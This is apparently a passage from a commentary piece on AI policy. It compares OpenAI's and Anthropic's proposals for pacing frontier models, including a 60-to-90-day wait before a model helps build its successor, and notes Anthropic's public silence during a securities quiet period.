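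Pachocki and Amodei both want safeguards to keep up with ability, but they'd measure ability differently. Amodei's November outline relies on safety standards and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor. Zvi says that Anthropic has said it prefers tests of specific abilities but hasn't named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Such tests are closer to the dangers people worry about and cover gains from post-training, but a company can write them only for abilities it has thought of.

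Whichever metric is used, the waiting period would give a company two or three months to discover an unforeseen ability before the model starts to influence its successor, though it wouldn't make the jump in capability smaller.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to OpenAI's proposal by the end of November 2026. Nathan Calvin, another commentator quoted by Zvi, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's October assessment contains Anthropic's loss figures, though he has no inside information. Securities law may explain the silence, because Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a *quiet period*, during which a company restricts what it says to investors, until 14 December. If it published its loss figures, shareholders might ask why it had left them out of the document it filed before the sale. According to Zvi, Anthropic also wrote in that document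 that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".
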